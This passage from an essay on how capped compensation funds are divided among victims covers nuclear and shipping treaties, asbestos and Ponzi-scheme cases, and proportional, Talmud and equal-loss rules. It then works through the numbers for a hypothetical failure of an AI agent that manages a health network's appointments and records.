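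The nuclear treaties differ on whether injured people should have priority. Under the 1997 version of the Vienna Convention, claims for death and personal injury come first if the damage exceeds the operator's limit or is likely to. The Paris Convention, which covers much of western Europe, leaves fair distribution to national law. The Convention on Supplementary Compensation reserves half of its international fund for damage outside the country where the accident happened, so foreign victims don't have to share all the money with a much larger number of domestic claimants.

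The 2010 HNS Convention, which covers chemicals and other dangerous substances carried by ship, gives claims for death and injury a more limited priority. They come first for up to two thirds of the available money, and any beyond that rank equally with other claims. The IOPC Funds' director expects the convention to come into force in 2027.

Suppose the fund holds $90 million, A and B have property claims of $30 million and $70 million, and C has an injury claim of $110 million. C first receives $60 million, which is two-thirds of the fund. The remaining $30 million covers a fifth of the unpaid claims, so the totals are $6 million for A, $14 million for B and $70 million for C. Without priority C would receive $47.1 million, and with strict priority C would receive all $90 million. The two-thirds limit gives injured people most of the benefit of strict priority and leaves some money for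 property owners.

In an American bankruptcy, most injured people rank alongside unpaid suppliers. Lenders with collateral can take it first, and the Bankruptcy Code then ranks certain wages and taxes ahead of ordinary debts. The Code also gives priority to claims for deaths and injuries that the debtor caused by driving while drunk, but any general priority for injured people would have to come from a special statute or treaty, or from an agreement among the creditors.

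### Settlements with a limited fund

Parties to a US class action sometimes try to create a capped fund by agreement. If the money really can't cover every claim, a court may let the settlement bind victims who never agreed to it. The Supreme Court set strict conditions for this in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard* (1999).

Fibreboard, a former asbestos manufacturer, and its insurers had agreed to a $1.535 billion settlement. The insurers would provide almost all of the money. Fibreboard would contribute about $500,000 of its own and keep a company worth around $235 million. The Court found three features in older limited-fund cases that a new settlement would normally need to share:

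- The total of the claims and the most that the fund could hold must show that there isn't enough money.
- All of the inadequate fund must go to the claimants.
- Claimants with the same kind of claim must receive fair treatment relative to one another.

The settlement failed on all three. The parties had negotiated the supposed limit themselves, and no court had independently established how much money was available. Fibreboard would have kept nearly all of its wealth. The class left out many thousands of people who had already sued, and it combined people whose interests conflicted. For example, people exposed to asbestos before 1959 had more valuable claims because of an old insurance policy, but nobody represented them separately.

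The Court observed that judges in the older cases usually achieved fairness by dividing the fund pro rata. It recognised that simple pro rata division is impossible when people haven't proved their claims or aren't ill yet. A settlement must then at least have procedures for treating different groups fairly, such as separate lawyers for groups with conflicting interests.

The first condition is hard to meet when losses are uncertain. If losses total between 120 and 300, a fund of 90 is clearly inadequate. With a fund of 150, the parties couldn't show that it was inadequate without better evidence, and the victims might have to sue one by one while the money ran down.

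### Fraud and the rising tide

American courts sometimes approve divisions that look like constrained equal losses (CEL), for example after a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays earlier investors with later investors' money. When the scheme collapses, some investors have already withdrawn part of what they put in and others have received nothing. A court appoints a receiver to collect and divide what is left.

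The receiver could pay everyone the same percentage of their net loss, which is their deposits minus their withdrawals. The "rising tide" method instead counts earlier withdrawals as part of what each investor has recovered. The first money goes to those who have recovered the smallest share of their deposits, until they catch up with the next group, and so on. If an investor deposited d and withdrew w, the payment is

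x = max(0, λd − w),

where the receiver sets λ so that the payments use up the fund. Suppose A, B and C each deposited 120, and the receiver has 90.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier withdrawals | 90 | 50 | 10 |
| Net loss | 30 | 70 | 110 |
| Payment under rising tide | 0 | 25 | 65 |
| Total recovered | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Payment in proportion to net loss | 12.9 | 30 | 47.1 |
| Total recovered | 102.9 | 80 | 57.1 |

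The rising-tide payments equal the CEL awards for claims of 30, 70 and 110. The two methods always match when everyone deposited the same amount, because investors with the same total recovery then have the same loss. If deposits differ, rising tide instead equalises the percentage of their deposits that investors recover. This is closer to paying in proportion to the original deposits, with withdrawals treated as advances that nobody has to return.

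In *SEC v. Huber* (2012), a federal appeals court upheld the rising-tide method and said that receivers appeared to use it more than any other. The argument for it is that withdrawals were usually other victims' money, so investors who withdrew a lot have already had part of their share. The main objection is that some investors get nothing more. In *SEC v. Byers* (2009), a judge rejected the method because about 45 percent of the investors would have received nothing from the receiver. Zero awards also make CEL unattractive for accident victims, but A's zero under the rising-tide method is easier to justify because A has already recovered more than anyone else.

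American bankruptcy law also allows something close to CEA for small debts. A company's repayment plan can put small unsecured claims in a separate "convenience class" and pay them in full or nearly so. Creditors with larger claims can sometimes join by reducing their claims to the class's limit. The law allows this to save administrative costs, since handling thousands of small claims for years could cost more than paying them. That reason would also apply to many small firms after a large accident, whether or not equal awards are fair.

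### What ranked classes commit a fund to

Outside these exceptions, payment within each class is usually proportional. Bankruptcy laws in many countries rank creditors and then pay each class pro rata (Flores-Szwagrzak, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar, *Priority and Proportionality in Bankruptcy*, 2020). The oil funds normally have only one class. The September 11th fund based its classes on filing dates and, unlike a bankruptcy court, paid something to each class without first paying the earlier ones in full.

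No compensation fund appears to have used the Talmud rule, probably in part because a flat percentage is easier to administer. An administrator can publish the percentage, apply it to each claim as it is settled, and raise it later. Under the Talmud rule, each award depends on the individual sizes of the other claims as well as their total, so the administrator would have to recalculate each award separately.

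Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues show that four requirements lead to ranking claimants in classes and paying each class proportionally. The rule must be consistent, at least for pairs of claimants, and small changes in the fund or the claims must not cause jumps in the awards. The other two requirements concern people who have the same claims against two funds. If everyone gets something from both funds, dividing the funds separately or together must give the same totals. The same must hold if both funds leave everyone with some loss.

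For example, suppose a fund of 60 faces claims of 30, 70 and 110, and a second fund of 90 faces the same claims. The proportional rule pays 8.6, 20 and 31.4 from the first fund and 12.9, 30 and 47.1 from the second. Each claimant's total is the same as if a single fund of 150 faced claims of 60, 140 and 220. The constrained equal awards rule (CEA) can violate the requirement that everyone receive something, and the constrained equal losses rule (CEL) can violate the requirement that everyone lose something.

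With two claimants, these requirements mean that either both receive the same percentage or one must be paid in full before the other gets anything. They rule out partial priority like that in the HNS Convention. Suppose injury claims of $110 million and property claims of $100 million arise against each of the same two funds, which hold $60 million and $90 million. The two-thirds rule pays the injured people $48.2 million from the first fund and $70 million from the second, or $118.2 million in total. If the funds and claims are combined, they get about $118.8 million. A difference of about half a million dollars out of $150 million seems acceptable if it avoids leaving property owners with nothing.

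Strict ranking has a larger drawback. Flores-Szwagrzak and colleagues prove that the plain proportional rule is the only one in this family under which equal claims always receive equal awards. It is also the only one that guarantees something to any claimant with a large enough claim, even if the fund can't pay everyone else in full. Under a rule that ranks injury claims first, a property owner could lose a hundred times as much as anyone else and still get nothing until the fund has paid every injury claim.

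Ranking claimants by class also violates self-duality, which requires a rule to produce the same awards whether it divides the money or the shortfall. If an administrator used the same ranking to divide the shortfall, the highest class would bear losses first. The administrator would have to reverse the ranking to get the original awards. A law that gives a class "priority" should therefore specify that the priority is for payment.

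The theorem doesn't determine who should be paid first. The oil spills suggest that ranking one claimant last may sometimes be easier than choosing which victims deserve priority. If C's claim of 110 belonged to a government that agreed to be paid last, a fund of 90 would pay A 27 and B 63, or 90 percent of their losses. If C ranked equally, they would receive only 43 percent. This only works if a large claimant can afford to lose everything it is owed, as the French and South Korean governments could.

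## How would the rules divide money after a frontier AI incident?

Administrators have decades of experience dividing capped funds among victims of oil spills and asbestos, but nobody seems to have published a calculation of how a rule would divide money among victims of an AI incident. The nearest work addresses other division problems. *Efficient liability assignment under shock propagation* (2026) uses the Shapley value to split liability among the parties along a chain, and *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (2026) uses a related idea to pay creators whose work contributes to AI-generated content. Applying the rules to AI victims is therefore an inference, and the incident below is hypothetical.

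An AI agent that manages appointments and records for a health network fails for several days. A million patients lose from $0 to $400 each in missed work and wasted journeys. A hundred firms, such as clinics and pharmacies, lose $2 million to $8 million each. Fifty people receive the wrong treatment, and their injuries cost $1 million to $5 million per person. Totals are in millions of dollars, and the width is the ceiling minus the floor.

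| Group | Total of floors | Total of ceilings | Total of widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 patients | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 firms | 200 | 800 | 600 |
| 50 injured people | 50 | 250 | 200 |
| Total | 250 | 1,450 | 1,200 |

The fund holds 500 million. That is large by current standards, since Trout and colleagues report that insurers limit AI policies to tens of millions.

### Dividing 500 million

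The fund can cover the floors, so the administrator pays those first, which leaves $250 million. One way to divide the rest is in proportion to the widths, which total $1,200 million. Each claimant then receives 20.8 percent of their width in addition to their floor, so a patient gets $83, a firm gets $2 million plus $1.25 million, and an injured person gets $1 million plus about $0.83 million.

The Talmud version caps each claimant's share of the $250 million at half the width of their claim, which is $200 for a patient, $3 million for a firm and $2 million for an injured person. The caps total $600 million, which exceeds the money available, so the administrator pays equal shares up to the caps. Every patient reaches the $200 cap, which uses $200 million. The administrator splits the other $50 million equally among the 150 firms and injured people, who get about $333,000 each.

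The administrator could also treat each group as one claimant. The caps would then be 200, 300 and 100 million, all above the 83.3 million that each group would get from an equal split.

| Method | Patients | Firms | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to widths | 83.3 | 325 | 91.7 |
| Talmud version, individuals | 200 | 233.3 | 66.7 |
| Talmud version, three groups | 83.3 | 283.3 | 133.3 |

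Counting groups instead of individuals doubles the money for injured people, although nobody's loss has changed. The Talmud version gives equal shares to claimants until they reach their caps, so a million patients with separate claims get a million shares, and a group that counts as one claimant gets one. Dividing in proportion to the widths pays 20.8 cents for every uncertain dollar, so merging or splitting claims changes nothing. (The patients' 83.3 million appears twice in the table only because they have exactly a third of the total width.)

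The way lawyers file claims can therefore matter more than the evidence. If one lawyer brings a class action for all the patients while everyone else files alone, there are 151 claimants under the Talmud version. Each claimant gets an equal share of about $1.66 million, which leaves each patient with $1.66 instead of $200. A fund that used this version would need to define "claimant" in its governing document before anyone knew which definition would help them.

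Patients may also receive more than they lost. If their losses were spread evenly between zero and $400, a flat payment of $200 would overpay those who lost less than $200 by about $50 million in total. A payment of $83 would reduce the total overpayment to about $9 million.

Dividing in proportion to the widths looks like the better choice here. It gives injured people less than the three-group method does, but that method favours them only because they are the smallest group. An administrator who wants to favour them can do it openly, for instance by counting each uncertain dollar of injury twice. The awards would then be about 71, 307 and 121 million, and still wouldn't depend on how people filed.

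### Dividing 200 million

A fund of 200 million can't cover the floors. The simplest responses are to pay 80 percent of every floor, or to pay the injured people's floors in full and give the rest of the fund to the firms.

| Method | Patients | Firms | Injured people |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to floors | 0 | 160 | 40 |
| Injury first | 0 | 150 | 50 |

Putting injury first raises each injured person's award from $800,000 to $1 million and costs each firm $100,000. The cost to firms is this low only because the priority stops at the floor. The injuries could cost up to $250 million in total, so giving priority to the full cost of each injury might use up the entire fund.

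The patients get nothing either way, because their floors are zero. If that seems too harsh, the fund could reserve a fixed sum for them. Paying each patient $20 would leave $20 million less for the firms and injured people, who would then recover 72 percent of their floors instead of 80 percent.

Li and colleagues use lower securities in such a severe shortage. With individual claims, these are zero for everyone here, because nothing would be left for any claimant after all the others received their floors. The Talmud version then splits the $200 million equally among 1,000,150 claimants, so a firm with a proven loss of $2 million gets $199.97, the same as a patient who may have lost nothing. If the claimants are instead treated as three groups, the firms get $166.7 million and the other two groups get $16.7 million each. A fund with many small claimants should not use the individual version.

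### Victims in several countries

The health network might treat patients in one country with a model developed by a company in another. Tran gives a similar example, in which a Southeast Asian firm builds a medical chatbot on an American open-source model and it gives people wrong information. The firm's liability is fairly clear, but the law is unsettled on whether the American developer is also liable. If only local firms have to pay, victims of the same failure may have to claim from separate funds of very different sizes.

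A single international fund would need rules that stop the host country from favouring its own victims. The IAEA's *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (1998) forbids discrimination by nationality or residence and reserves half of its international fund for damage abroad. Foreign victims can draw on the reserved half only for damage that the other half leaves unpaid.

Suppose a fifth of the floors in the example belong to foreign victims, giving them claims of 50 million and domestic victims claims of 200 million. Equal treatment would pay both groups 80 percent of their claims. Under the treaty's formula, everyone shares the first 100 million and recovers 40 percent. Foreign victims then need only another 30 million from the reserved half to be paid in full, which leaves 70 million that domestic victims can't receive. This works for the treaty because governments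 contribute money only as needed. A fund that already holds the cash should release the unused part to domestic victims, who would then recover 75 percent.

It's also hard to say which country counts as the domestic one after an AI incident. A reactor stands in one place, and the treaty normally gives the courts there sole jurisdiction. An AI model may come from one country, run in a data centre in a second and disrupt clinics in five others. A non-discrimination rule would be easier to apply than a reserve, because it doesn't require anyone to decide where the incident happened.

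### A million small claims

Handling a claim could easily cost more than $83. Even at $30 per patient, the administrator would spend $30 million, leaving $220 million to divide after the floors. Dividing that in proportion to the widths would give each patient $73. The fund would therefore spend $30 million to deliver $73 million to patients, and the firms and injured people would bear two thirds of that $30 million.

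The oil funds have faced this problem with claims from small fisheries. IOPC Funds' *Guidance for Member States* (2014) warns that assessing small claims one by one is likely to cost more than the claims are worth, and recommends assessing similar claims together. Group assessment worked after the 2006 *Solar 1* spill in the Philippines, where the fund could quickly pay valid claims and reject invalid ones. After the *Hebei Spirit* spill, however, assessors had to examine each claim from the 59,000 people who gathered seafood by hand, because few of them belonged to a fishing association and the South Korean government had lent many of them money and taken over their rights individually.

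A health network could group patients by what its records show, such as a cancelled scan or a late prescription, and pay a standard amount for each. Under the Talmud version, the administrator would have to specify that patients in a group still count separately when the fund divides the money. Otherwise, grouping them to save paperwork could cut their awards to almost nothing.

Computer logs may make this easier than it was for the fishers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed, written rules to estimate from an agent's log the loss a customer could claim. Experts checked 300 of these estimates and accepted 295 unchanged. The method is for pricing insurance, and much of the testing used simulated customers. Still, a fund could use similar rules to set every claimant's floor and ceiling by the same standard.

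The division rule also affects how much checking is worthwhile. If 60 percent of the patients lost nothing, a perfectly accurate check would save an average of $120 per patient under the Talmud version and $50 under the proportional one. If that check cost $80 per patient, it would be worth doing only under the Talmud version.

### One model failing in many places

The same faulty model may be running in other health networks. If it causes identical damage in a second network, the money available depends on how the fund defines an incident. The nuclear convention counts a series of occurrences with the same origin as one incident. Under that definition, the two networks would share $500 million, and their floors would use up all of it. Each firm would get $2 million, each injured person would get $1 million, and the two million patients would get nothing. If the failures counted as two incidents,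 each network would have its own $500 million, and the first network's patients would still get $83 each.

Insurers have the opposite interest from the victims here, because they want to limit what they owe for a single defect. Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi-billion dollar risks emerge* reports that Kevin Kalinich, head of cyber at the insurance broker Aon, thinks the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from an agent at one company, but not a thousand losses at once from a failure further up the supply chain.

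A shared cause also makes total losses harder to predict. Suppose that every firm lost $8 million if the agent also overwrote the backups and $2 million if it didn't, so the firms' total is either 800 million or 200 million. Xu and colleagues calculate how much uncertainty remains in the average loss per customer when there are very many customers. In the simplest case, the variance approaches

q(1 − q) × (average loss with the common failure − average loss without it)²,

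where q is the chance of the common failure. With an even chance and a difference of $6 million, the standard deviation is $3 million per firm, however many firms there are.

This makes the question about the backups very important to the other victims. The table assumes that investigators answer it while the patients' and injured people's losses are still uncertain. The administrator then divides the 500 million again in proportion to the widths, or in proportion to the floors if the fund can't cover the floors.

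| What investigators find | Each patient | Each firm | Each injured person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $83 | $3.25 million | $1.83 million |
| Backups survived, firms lost $2 million | $167 | $2 million | $2.67 million |
| Backups lost, firms lost $8 million | $0 | $4.71 million | $0.59 million |

In the last row, the firms' certain losses have risen to $800 million, so the floors exceed the fund. Injured people then receive less than the $1 million floor that the fund at first appeared able to pay. Paying floors early is therefore unsafe if later evidence can raise someone else's floor. The administrator has to fix the ranges on a set date, or keep early payments low enough that they would not exceed anyone's share under the worst possible finding. It should also investigate the backups before individual claims, because a single finding about them would settle the largest uncertainty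 in the fund.

### Disputed causes

The developer may blame the health network for giving the agent too much access, while the network blames the developer's model. In testimony to the US Senate, Kalinich (2025) asked whether responsibility for an agent's mistakes would fall on the developer, the business that used the agent or the person who set its parameters. The answer affects the size of the claims as well as who pays them.

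*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors assign fault for AI harm, includes a rule under which victims who are at least half to blame get nothing. On a loss of $100,000, a victim who is 49 percent to blame recovers $51,000, while one who is 50 percent to blame recovers nothing. Such a rule could reduce a firm's floor from $2 million to zero.

Suppose 20 of the hundred firms ignored a warning to switch the agent off. They may be half to blame, or a court may find that the warning was too vague to matter, so their losses now range from zero to $8 million. The sum of the floors falls to $210 million, and the remaining $290 million covers 23.4 percent of the widths. Each of the 20 firms gets $1.87 million instead of $3.25 million, before anyone has decided whether it did anything wrong. The other 80 get $3.40 million each. Firms therefore have a reason to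 accuse one another of carelessness, even if they agree about what the agent did.

Under proportionate liability, which the study also describes, each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, even if the others have no money. If a court finds the developer 30 percent responsible and the bankrupt health network 70 percent, victims can claim only 30 percent of their losses from the developer's fund. The ceilings for those claims total 435 million, so a fund of 500 million can pay every claim in full. As with contract limits on liability, this removes the shortfall, but victims still bear most of their losses.

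Investigators can try to separate the developer's fault from the network's. Trout and colleagues suggest running the same prompts on the underlying model without the customer's software, and checking the customer's instructions and training data. They expect few claims to be large enough to justify this work. A fund could do it once for all victims, but some evidence may be gone by then. For example, if text on an outside website misled the agent, someone may have changed or deleted the page.

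### Insurers and governments that want repayment

Some of the firms will have insurance, and an insurer that pays a firm usually takes over its claim. This can change the division without changing any loss. If a single insurer takes over all hundred firms' claims and counts as one claimant, the Talmud version for individuals gives those claims 201 million instead of 233.3 million, and the injured people 99 million instead of 66.7 million. This may be welcome, but it depends on how many insurers the firms used. Counting the original victims as the claimants would avoid the problem, and dividing in proportion to the widths avoids it without a special definition of a claimant.

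A government might also pay patients immediately and seek repayment later. Spain did something similar after the *Prestige* oil spill. According to IOPC Funds, Spain made €249.5 million available to pay certain victims in full if they gave up their other claims. It wasn't ready to start reclaiming the money from the shipowner's fund until 2013, about ten years after the first law providing for these payments. It also risked recovering less than it had paid if the fund assessed losses more strictly than Spain had. Patients who lost $100 would probably prefer immediate payment to a long claims process, and the government could bear the delay much more easily.

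Governments can help other claimants more by agreeing to be paid last, but only if they hold a large share of the claims. The IOPC Funds give the example of a hypothetical oil spill with claims of 435 million and a compensation limit of 310 million, enough to pay about 70 percent of each claim. If the government holds 184 million of the claims and agrees to be paid last, everyone else can be paid in full. If it holds only 24 million, the others get about 75 percent of what they claimed.

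In the health network example, a government that owned 25 of the hundred firms would have floors totaling 50 million. If it were paid last from a fund of 200 million, the other 75 firms and all the injured people would recover their floors in full, but the patients would still get nothing.

Companies can also agree to let other claimants be paid first. After the *Erika* spill, the oil company Total, which had chartered the ship, volunteered to be paid last, after even the French government, and recovered none of its costs from the fund. An AI developer that paid for repairs after an incident could do the same. A law could reasonably require this, since a company that may have caused the harm shouldn't compete with the victims for the money.
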